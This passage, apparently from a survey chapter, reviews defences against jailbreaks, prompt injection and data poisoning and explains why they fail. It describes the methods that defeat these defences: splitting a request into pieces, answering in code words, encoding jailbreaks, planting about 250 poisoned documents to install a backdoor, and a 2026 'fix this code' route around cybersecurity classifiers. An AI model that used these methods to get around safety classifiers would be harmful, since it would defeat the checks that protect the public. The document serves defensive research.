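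Suffixes from gradient attacks are fragile. Robey and colleagues found that changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their full defence, SmoothLLM, also reduced the success rate of one attack to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewording a request in ordinary sentences. PAIR's success rate only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4, presumably because a sentence with a few typos keeps its meaning. An attack that the team adapted to SmoothLLM did no better than the original, but they had optimised it against an approximation of the defence, so a stronger adapted attack may exist.

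The system has to generate N answers for every request, but two copies were enough to reduce the gradient attack's success on Vicuna from 98% to 14% with the most effective kind of change. The typing errors also make the model less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. To reduce this loss, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the typing errors with changes that preserve meaning.

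Rewriting can also cause harmful answers. Hong and colleagues found cases in which a defence turned a safe answer into a harmful one. Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect when they randomly split words into smaller tokens. This weakened adversarial suffixes, but Vicuna then answered 11% of harmful requests that had no suffix, up from 6%. Its training to refuse apparently depended partly on the usual way of splitting words.

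### What erase-and-check guarantees

SmoothLLM's formula is only useful if the attack is fragile. Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attacker found the attack. Its simplest version defends against text added to the end of a request. A safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to the last d. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

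Write P for a harmful request and α for the added suffix. The guarantee is:

If the filter flags P, then erase-and-check flags P + α for every α of at most d tokens.

The proof is that when the procedure has removed exactly as many tokens as the attacker added, what remains is P, which the filter flags. The proof holds for every suffix of that length, including those nobody has found yet.

With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee covered 92% of 520 harmful requests, because Llama 2 flagged 92% of them in their original form. This version also let 97% of harmless prompts through with up to 20 tokens removed. A small classifier trained for the purpose flagged all 120 of its test requests.

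However, the guarantee covers only attacks that add up to d tokens to an otherwise unchanged request, and only when the filter recognises the original request as harmful. An attacker can avoid it by rewording or translating the request, or by adding more than d tokens.

The number of checks grows quickly when the defence must also cover additions elsewhere in the prompt. For a 100-token prompt, covering a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 20 extra checks, covering a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere takes about 2,000, and covering up to six tokens scattered anywhere takes about 1.3 billion. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, even the fast classifier took 28 seconds per prompt for six scattered tokens.

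Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, and these errors were independent, 21 checks would flag 2.1%. The service with 10 million requests would then block about 208,000 harmless ones, instead of the 10,000 a single check would block. The real increase should be smaller, since the filter checks nearly the same text each time.

### Cleaning images

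For images, the equivalent of paraphrasing is to have a generative model redraw the picture. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses a diffusion model, the type of image generator that starts from noise and refines it into a picture. DiffPure adds some random noise to the incoming picture, has the diffusion model remove it again, and passes the result to the classifier:

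noisy picture = √a · picture + √(1 − a) · noise

The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the developer adds more noise. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the attacker has changed each by 0.06. With a = 0.9, the noise has a typical size of 0.32, about five times the attacker's change, while large shapes remain visible. The attack still works if the developer adds too little noise, but adding too much forces the diffusion model to generate most of the picture afresh, which may turn a cat into a dog.

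In Nie and colleagues' tests, DiffPure beat the best adversarial training by up to 7.7 percentage points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Against kinds of attack that the adversarial training had not included, it was up to 36 points better. Cleaning has this advantage because the diffusion model doesn't need to be trained on examples of attacks.

Later results are much less favourable. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that cleaning rarely restores the original picture, and mostly smooths the attacker's changes into a weaker form. *TARO* (2026) reports a test on small photographs, using an attack that was designed for this kind of defence and makes changes resembling natural variation. The classifier behind the standard version of DiffPure got none of the attacked photographs right. Researchers have built similar defences for text, and *Adversarial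 Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, found no published adaptive attack that had broken the main ones. Given the results for images, that may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough.

Cleaning can also remove details that the user needs. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) tested DiffPure on models that answer questions about pictures. DiffPure restored their captions for attacked pictures to nearly normal quality, but it did worse than a method based on JPEG compression on questions about text in the picture. Cleaning is unlikely to help against instructions that an attacker writes visibly in a picture, because any setting that keeps the user's text readable will keep the attacker's text readable too.

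### Marking text as data

Spotlighting defends against indirect prompt injection by marking untrusted text (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, 2024). The system prompt explains the marks and tells the model not to obey anything marked, but the model isn't trained to respect them, as it is in StruQ. The simplest version, delimiting, puts a special symbol before and after the document. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that every part of the document carries the mark. Encoding converts the whole document into base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits that capable models can read directly.

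Hines and colleagues tested these on 1,000 documents, each containing a simple injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a warning without marks had almost no effect, and delimiting roughly halved an attack success rate of about 60%. When the task was to summarise the document, datamarking reduced the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo made many more mistakes with encoded text, so the team recommends encoding only for more capable models.

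They advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the system prompt can copy the delimiter and make the document appear to end early. Using a random delimiter for each request prevents this. If the application picks five symbols from a set of 50, the attacker has one chance in 312.5 million of guessing the delimiter.

A secret marker still doesn't force the model to ignore the text it marks. Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to early telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as callers' voices, at different frequencies. This prevented accidental interference, but people could imitate the tones to make free calls.

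This weakness may be why spotlighting was among the defences that Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat almost every time. The successful attacks were of the same types that work on an unprotected model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, offers another explanation. Google's researchers inserted markers every eight characters and found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injection's trigger phrases. If so, the model had not learned which text to distrust, and an injection that survives the splitting could still work. Spotlighting may still add some protection when developers combine it with other layers.

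### Screening training data

Developers can also filter training data. False alarms matter less here, because the developer loses a document and no user gets a refusal. But an attacker may need to get only a few documents past the filter.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities of how few poisoned documents can create a backdoor in a language model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 created the backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest models trained on more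 than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with examples that taught it to answer harmful requests containing a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

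Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, the attacker's work stays the same as models grow, while the developer has more data to screen. With a filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker would only have to plant 2,500 to get 250 through.

The experiments tested a fairly harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, and don't show whether subtler behaviours or much larger models would need more poisoned documents. Each poisoned document was also mostly random tokens, which a perplexity test would probably catch.

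Other poisoned data is harder to recognise. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned examples with little effect of their own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean examples of the same kind. A developer who tests each dataset separately may therefore miss the risk. Testing the finished model can also miss the backdoor, because the model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger.

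### Simple attacks at low cost

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful part of a broader defence, because they are easy to deploy and they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. An operator can add or replace one without retraining the model, and a small classifier needs very little compute. Even SmoothLLM, one of the more compute-intensive filters, typically needs at most 20 answers per request, a tiny fraction of the queries that the gradient attack needs to produce one suffix. This comparison somewhat favours the defence, because an attacker can reuse a good suffix, while the operator has to run the filter on every request.

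Operators can also reduce the harm from false alarms by not refusing every flagged request. Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. Most users then get the model's normal answer, and users whose harmless prompts are flagged get a slightly worse answer instead of none.

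## Filtering what comes out

An output filter checks the answer after the model has decoded a disguised request, while an input filter has to judge the request before that. An answer that is useful to the attacker must contain the harmful content in some form, so the output filter can look for that content without recognising the attack.

However, the attacker can also ask the model to disguise its answer. Chatbots also usually display text as they generate it. Waiting to filter the complete answer delays every user, but checking it in stages may let the user read something harmful before the filter stops it.

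### Searching for known secrets

The simplest output filters search for text that must never appear. If a company's assistant has a password in its system prompt, an ordinary program can block any response that contains it. An attacker whose prompt gets the model to reveal the password can't turn off the filter the same way, because the program only matches text and doesn't follow instructions.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested an output filter against an adaptive attacker. They put three secrets in the system prompt of an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used the same model to attack it. The attacker sent ten prompts per round and used the most successful ones to write the next ten, for up to 500 rounds. An input filter allowed a near-complete leak after 39 rounds, and instructions never to reveal the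 secrets failed after 49. Of the defences that relied on the model following instructions, the longest-lasting put security rules at the start and end of the prompt. It lasted 277 rounds, although a 25-round test had found nothing worse than a minor leak. The output filter, which blocked any response containing text from the system prompt, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

But this test could hardly have found a leak, because the filter and the program that scored the leaks both looked for exact matches. The filter therefore blocked almost anything the program would have counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model reworded, encoded or spelled out one character at a time. Most of the team work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of security testing, and the paper recommends its tools.

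Exact checks are still useful because their behaviour is predictable. They suit passwords, account numbers and other data that someone can list in advance. Even then, it's safer to keep a password out of the prompt and let separate software use it, since the model can't reveal something it never received. Exact checks don't work for weapon instructions, because nobody can list every text that would help someone build a weapon.

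### Learning what to block

When developers can't list the forbidden outputs, they train a classifier on examples or compare each output with general concepts. The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, uses comparison. It converts the finished picture into a list of numbers, v, and compares this with a stored list, cᵢ, for each of several sexual concepts:

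block the picture if cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any concept i

The cosine is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction, and tᵢ is the threshold for concept i. The checker can block a nude picture even if the prompt never mentioned nudity. But it only covers the concepts on its list, so it may miss a forged photograph of a politician. People who run the generator on their own computers can also remove the checker.

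Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, are one of the best-documented examples for text. Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a set of rules about what the classifiers should allow and block. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A language model then uses the rules to write many example requests and responses, and Anthropic varies their style and language. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples and on harmless requests written by a contractor, which help reduce false refusals. If the rules change, the company can generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

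The 2025 system had one classifier for the request and another for the response. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests and needed 23.7% more computing power. Participants in a public competition to break it found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in further tests. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless and have the model put them together. They could also have the model answer in terms that made sense only alongside the request, such as code words defined in the request. The output classifier received only the response, so it couldn't interpret such answers.

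Disguises like these often make the model less capable, so an attacker may get past the filter but receive a poor answer. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between those two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

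### Reading the request and response together

Anthropic's redesign, published in January 2026, starts with an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the request. The classifier first checks the request alone, then the growing response in batches of tokens. Including the response helps it detect requests disguised with code words, and a request split into pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to assemble them.

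To compare designs, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Each participant tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

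Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to Anthropic's version of the old design, and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the old design worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to develop. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. But the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, because it used a larger model to check the responses.

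A cascade reduces this cost by using a cheap classifier to decide which exchanges need an expensive one. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and q is the share of exchanges that the cheap one passes on, the average cost is:

c₁ + q · c₂

In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges to it. The average compute per exchange was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second classifier on every exchange. Newer models and more efficient software reduced it further, and the complete cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier.

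The first classifier uses less compute than the second. Its false alarms only lead to a second check, but any attack it misses never reaches the second classifier. Anthropic therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier tests, though it may flag a smaller share of new attacks.

### Activation probes

About three quarters of the cascade's cost came from the cheap classifier, which had to process every exchange. In the final design, Anthropic replaced it with an activation probe. The protected model already calculates thousands of internal numbers for each token, and the probe reuses them:

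zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ is the list of internal numbers from every layer of the model at token t. Training sets the weights W and the constant b. The score zₜ can be any number, and the second line converts it into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%.

The probe needs very little computation because it only multiplies and adds numbers the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built on the smaller Gemma 3 4B would take about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

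A single unusual token can produce a high score by accident, so during training Anthropic averages the scores over 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each. That token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score of −1.375 gives about 20%. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it then has to store only one number.

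Training also has to deal with labels that apply to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may start with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph, because half of its examples carry the label "harmful". Anthropic instead gives each token's error a weight:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

The sum covers all scored tokens in the exchange. A token with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3, so the probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large effect on training. This suits a filter that checks text as it appears, because one alarm is enough to end the response.

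On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the cheap classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the expensive one. However, it also flagged more harmless scientific requests. The final system therefore uses the probe to select suspicious exchanges, sends those to an external classifier, and combines the two scores:

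z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the final score is 0.65. The system blocks the response if the final score is above the operator's threshold, so an extreme classifier score can outweigh the probe's. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

### Why different kinds of classifier help

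Combining the probe with an external classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers, even though the probe uses far less compute. To explain this, Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked the recorded attacks. The probe and the external classifier ranked them less similarly than the two external classifiers did, which suggests that the probe's errors are more independent of the external classifier's.

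A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two scores have errors of the same typical size, with variance v, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The error in their average then has variance:

v · (1 + ρ) / 2

If the correlation ρ is 0.9, averaging removes 5% of the variance, but if ρ is 0.3, it removes 35%. (These correlations are illustrative and don't come from Anthropic's tests.) Two external classifiers are likely to do poorly on the same attacks, because both read the text and started as language models. The probe was trained on much the same examples, but it reads the protected model's internal states, which may contain information that is hard to recover from the text.

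Anthropic also argues that attackers will find internal states harder to manipulate than outputs. The comparison of rankings was a static test, so it doesn't show whether an adaptive attacker could find inputs that defeat both parts at once. The researchers also chose the best weighting for each pair on the same attacks they used to test it, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they would on new data. This probably matters little for the probe and external classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well.

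### How strong the evidence is

The table compares the four designs. It shows how much compute each set of classifiers uses relative to the old design, not relative to running Claude.

| Design | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 (13 found) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 (2 found) | 0.038% |
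| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 (5 found) | 0.036% |
| Probe and external classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 (1 found) | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is large and fairly easy to verify. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The change in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original 2025 system to 0.05% in the final one, but its newer version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the cascade did. Many of the remaining refusals may be false alarms, since attacks are a small share of traffic.

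The evidence for improved security rests on very few discoveries. In 198,000 queries, participants found one vulnerability in the final system. If that system were no stronger than the old design, and the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems were spread randomly over all the queries, the final system would still have had one or none about 15% of the time. The tests also differed in other ways. Anthropic changed the rewards and four of the eight questions after the second test, and the designs protected different Claude models.

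No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. Participants had found none for the cascade either, but experts working outside the reward programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic says government testers also found a universal jailbreak for an earlier set of safeguards, which led the company to restructure them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, later used an automated method to find universal jailbreaks for both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier that protected GPT-5. A developer's own programme failing to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

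Anthropic's comparisons also all concern one domain, weapons of mass destruction, in which developers have invested heavily. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. A company can't assume that the same classifier design will protect as well against harms such as fraud or harassment without new rules, training examples and tests.

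Anthropic's test on recorded attacks counted a response as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if much of the harmful text had already appeared, so the attacks' true success rate may be higher. The company also found that faults in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks. For example, a configuration error that sends some traffic around the classifier leaves that traffic unprotected, however accurate the classifier is.

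### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In cybersecurity, the same response can help both an attacker and a defender, so reading the text accurately isn't enough to decide whether to block it. This problem led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws. Fable 5 had additional classifiers that redirected suspicious cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 with these classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

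Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way around the classifiers. Kahn (2026) explains in *'Fix this code'* that Fable 5 refused to review code for security flaws but agreed to repair the same code. The model had to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to locate flaws. The researchers also used the model's output to produce scripts that tested the repairs, though this took several manual steps.

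Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury Secretary about the technique on 11 June. The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing them without government approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

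Government officials considered the technique a serious breach. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said it bypassed the safeguards separating the public from Mythos's cyber capabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon had called senior officials with concerns, and that a person familiar with the government's thinking described Anthropic as overconfident.

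Anthropic disagreed with both the assessment and the response. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones found the same flaws, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

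Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denies that the report described a bypass. She argues that defenders need models that can find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and that a developer can't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris noted that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about the value of such models than about Amazon's findings.

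The tests on weaker models are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers little they couldn't already get, but they don't show how much the technique could have achieved. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Results on such code don't show whether the technique would have led Fable 5 to flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find, as the government feared. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, concluded in late June that the incident's severity was still contested.

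Anthropic claims that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but CNAS also reports, citing Anthropic's own documentation, that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak worked for only some kinds of harmful request.

### Where to draw the line

After the dispute, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to distinguish. The classifiers should let people repair simple or known flaws, but block them from writing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Finding flaws that those models can also find falls in between. Anthropic would like to allow most of this work, but it deliberately blocks much of it as a "safety margin", so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still can't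 reach anything very dangerous.

These categories depend partly on facts that the text doesn't contain. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed the flaw just before then would have given an attacker a powerful new method of attack. The same response today would add nothing, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A classifier trained on the response alone can't tell these cases apart, and the right boundary between categories will keep changing as other models improve.

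Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that takes this into account. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools receives the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Amazon's demonstration would probably receive that rating if Anthropic's tests are right. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in how the scale rates this case.

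The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, not to variations designed to avoid the classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

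Moussouris had predicted that any fix would hinder defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the new classifier does, because coding and debugging are their daily work. Attackers can switch to models without such restrictions, and most defenders will never qualify for Mythos. Even before the new classifier, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, false alarms kept several independent testers from fully measuring Fable 5's abilities, because it refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

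Anthropic has since relaxed the filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company expected Fable 5.1, released in September, to intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions. Some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the new model, but these figures don't show whether less serious attacks now succeed more often.

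## What can be proved about the limits of filtering

Better training data or a larger classifier may fix some of the failures described so far, but several theorems rule out a perfect filter. Each theorem rests on assumptions about the filter, the model or the attacker, and a defender can sometimes avoid the limit by making one of those assumptions false.

### Deciding what a text means

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish filters that check a text's form, such as a list of banned words, from filters that check its meaning. Software can check form exactly. To analyse filters that check meaning, the paper applies Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

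Suppose a bakery has a secret cake recipe and a chatbot that can write programs. A filter has to block exactly those programs that would print the recipe. For any program Q, there is a second program that runs Q without showing its output and then prints the recipe. This second program prints the recipe if and only if Q finishes. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

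Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If there is no such algorithm, any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

These errors may still be rare. The bakery's filter could run each program for a million steps and block any that printed the recipe or hadn't finished. It would stop every program that prints the recipe, and the only harmless programs it blocked would be slow ones. Real models also have a maximum output length, so a perfect filter exists in principle as an enormous list, although compiling it may be impossible in practice.

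Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error, though a low average error offers little protection against an adaptive attacker.

### Codes and permitted parts

Glukhov and colleagues have a second argument, which also covers outputs of limited length. Suppose the bakery's secret ingredient is cardamom, and a customer tells the chatbot to write "vanilla" whenever it means "cardamom". A filter that checks only the answer detects just an ordinary word. With a suitable code, any text can stand for any other. If the filter must block every text that the reader could decode into something forbidden, and it has no access to the reader's code, it has to block everything or nothing.

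The result assumes the model can follow the code accurately. It also doesn't apply to an exchange classifier, which may find the code in the request. However, if the request describes the code as a program, the filter may have to work out what that program does, which is undecidable in general.

The customer may not need a code. The chatbot may list a cake's ingredients for people with allergies, give its nutritional values to people on a diet, and tell someone else how long it bakes. An experienced baker could combine these answers into something close to the recipe. Each answer is permitted, and a filter that checks each conversation separately never has all the parts.

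Even if an output filter permits only "yes" and "no", twenty answers can identify one ingredient among 2^20, or about a million. The filter could prevent this only by allowing only one possible answer to each question.

The composition argument reveals little about how hard a real attack is. The attacker has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together, and this may be the main difficulty. For example, an attacker who requests a text one letter at a time must already know what the letters spell. An input filter may also stop the model from answering the requests. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

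### When the filter has less compute than the model

Undecidability applies however much computing power the filter has. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, instead prove a limit for filters that are much faster than the model they protect. The peer-reviewed version is Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. In plain words, the theorem is:

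If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there are a model and an attacker such that the attacker's prompts make the model produce harmful output but cannot be distinguished from the harmless prompts by any filter that runs significantly faster than the model.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a predictable amount of time to solve. The classic version asks for the remainder when a very large power is divided by n:

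r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers. The standard assumption is that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r over and over, t times. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

With r = 2, n = 33 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can get the same result faster by dividing the exponent, 1,024, by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, keeping the remainder, 4, and calculating 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, n is far too large for anyone to find its prime factors easily.

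In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, then hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The filter can't detect the puzzle, so it must flag these attacks at almost the same rate as harmless prompts. To catch half the attacks, for example, it would have to block about half the harmless prompts.

The theorem shows that a model vulnerable to this attack exists, but not that every model is vulnerable. Ball and colleagues designed their model to look for a hidden puzzle in each prompt, solve it and obey the result. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem by concluding that it applies to any filter-based system.

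Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter has to work with any model, and that real models already show similar behaviour. In their tests, encoding a fixed list of jailbreaks increased the share that got past one small filter from 34% to between 66% and 88%. This illustrates the gap in ability, but a developer could train a filter to recognise simple codes, which are much weaker than time-lock puzzles.

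The theorem also depends on unproved assumptions about cryptography. For example, a large quantum computer could quickly solve the classic time-lock puzzle, although cryptographers have since built versions based on a problem that may resist quantum computers.

### Harm that appears after release

Ball and colleagues prove a companion result for output filters, which holds even when the filter uses more compute than the model. They construct a model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The harm can arise after the output passes the filter, because a recipient may have more time than the filter to solve a puzzle hidden in the output, or because the harm may emerge only when somebody acts on it. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding customers with certain characteristics.

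The proof uses a model and a measure of harm that were both constructed for it. The result doesn't apply when harm is easy to recognise, as it is in plainly written instructions for a weapon. The theorem about input filters also doesn't rule out that an output filter could catch a plain answer to a disguised request.

### Filters that rewrite requests

Ball and colleagues extend their input result to filters that edit prompts, provided the hidden request survives the edits in the way a robust watermark would. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, reach a limit on rewriting without any cryptography. They prove that a rewriting filter can't have all three of these properties:

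- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It rewrites similar prompts in similar ways.
- It makes every prompt safe.

To see why, imagine all prompts on a line from 0 to 1, where a prompt's position is its risk and anything below 0.5 is safe. The filter leaves safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because similar prompts must have similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe.

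This failure may be limited to 0.5, since the filter could still turn 0.6 into 0.4 and 0.7 into 0.3. Bhatt and colleagues show that a larger unsafe region remains if risk rises faster near the boundary than rewriting can lower it.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs by computer, so the mathematics is sound, but the result is less relevant in practice because many real filters don't fit its assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover output filters, changes to the model itself, or filters that reject prompts. Text doesn't fit the assumptions either, because there is no smooth path from one prompt to the next. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that a filter that makes everything safe must give some different prompts the same rewrite. Operators may be happy with that if the prompts are harmful and all become the same harmless request.

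### Behaviour that training makes rare

The theorems so far concern filters around a model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether training can make the model safe enough to need less filtering. They treat the model's output distribution, P, as a mixture:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

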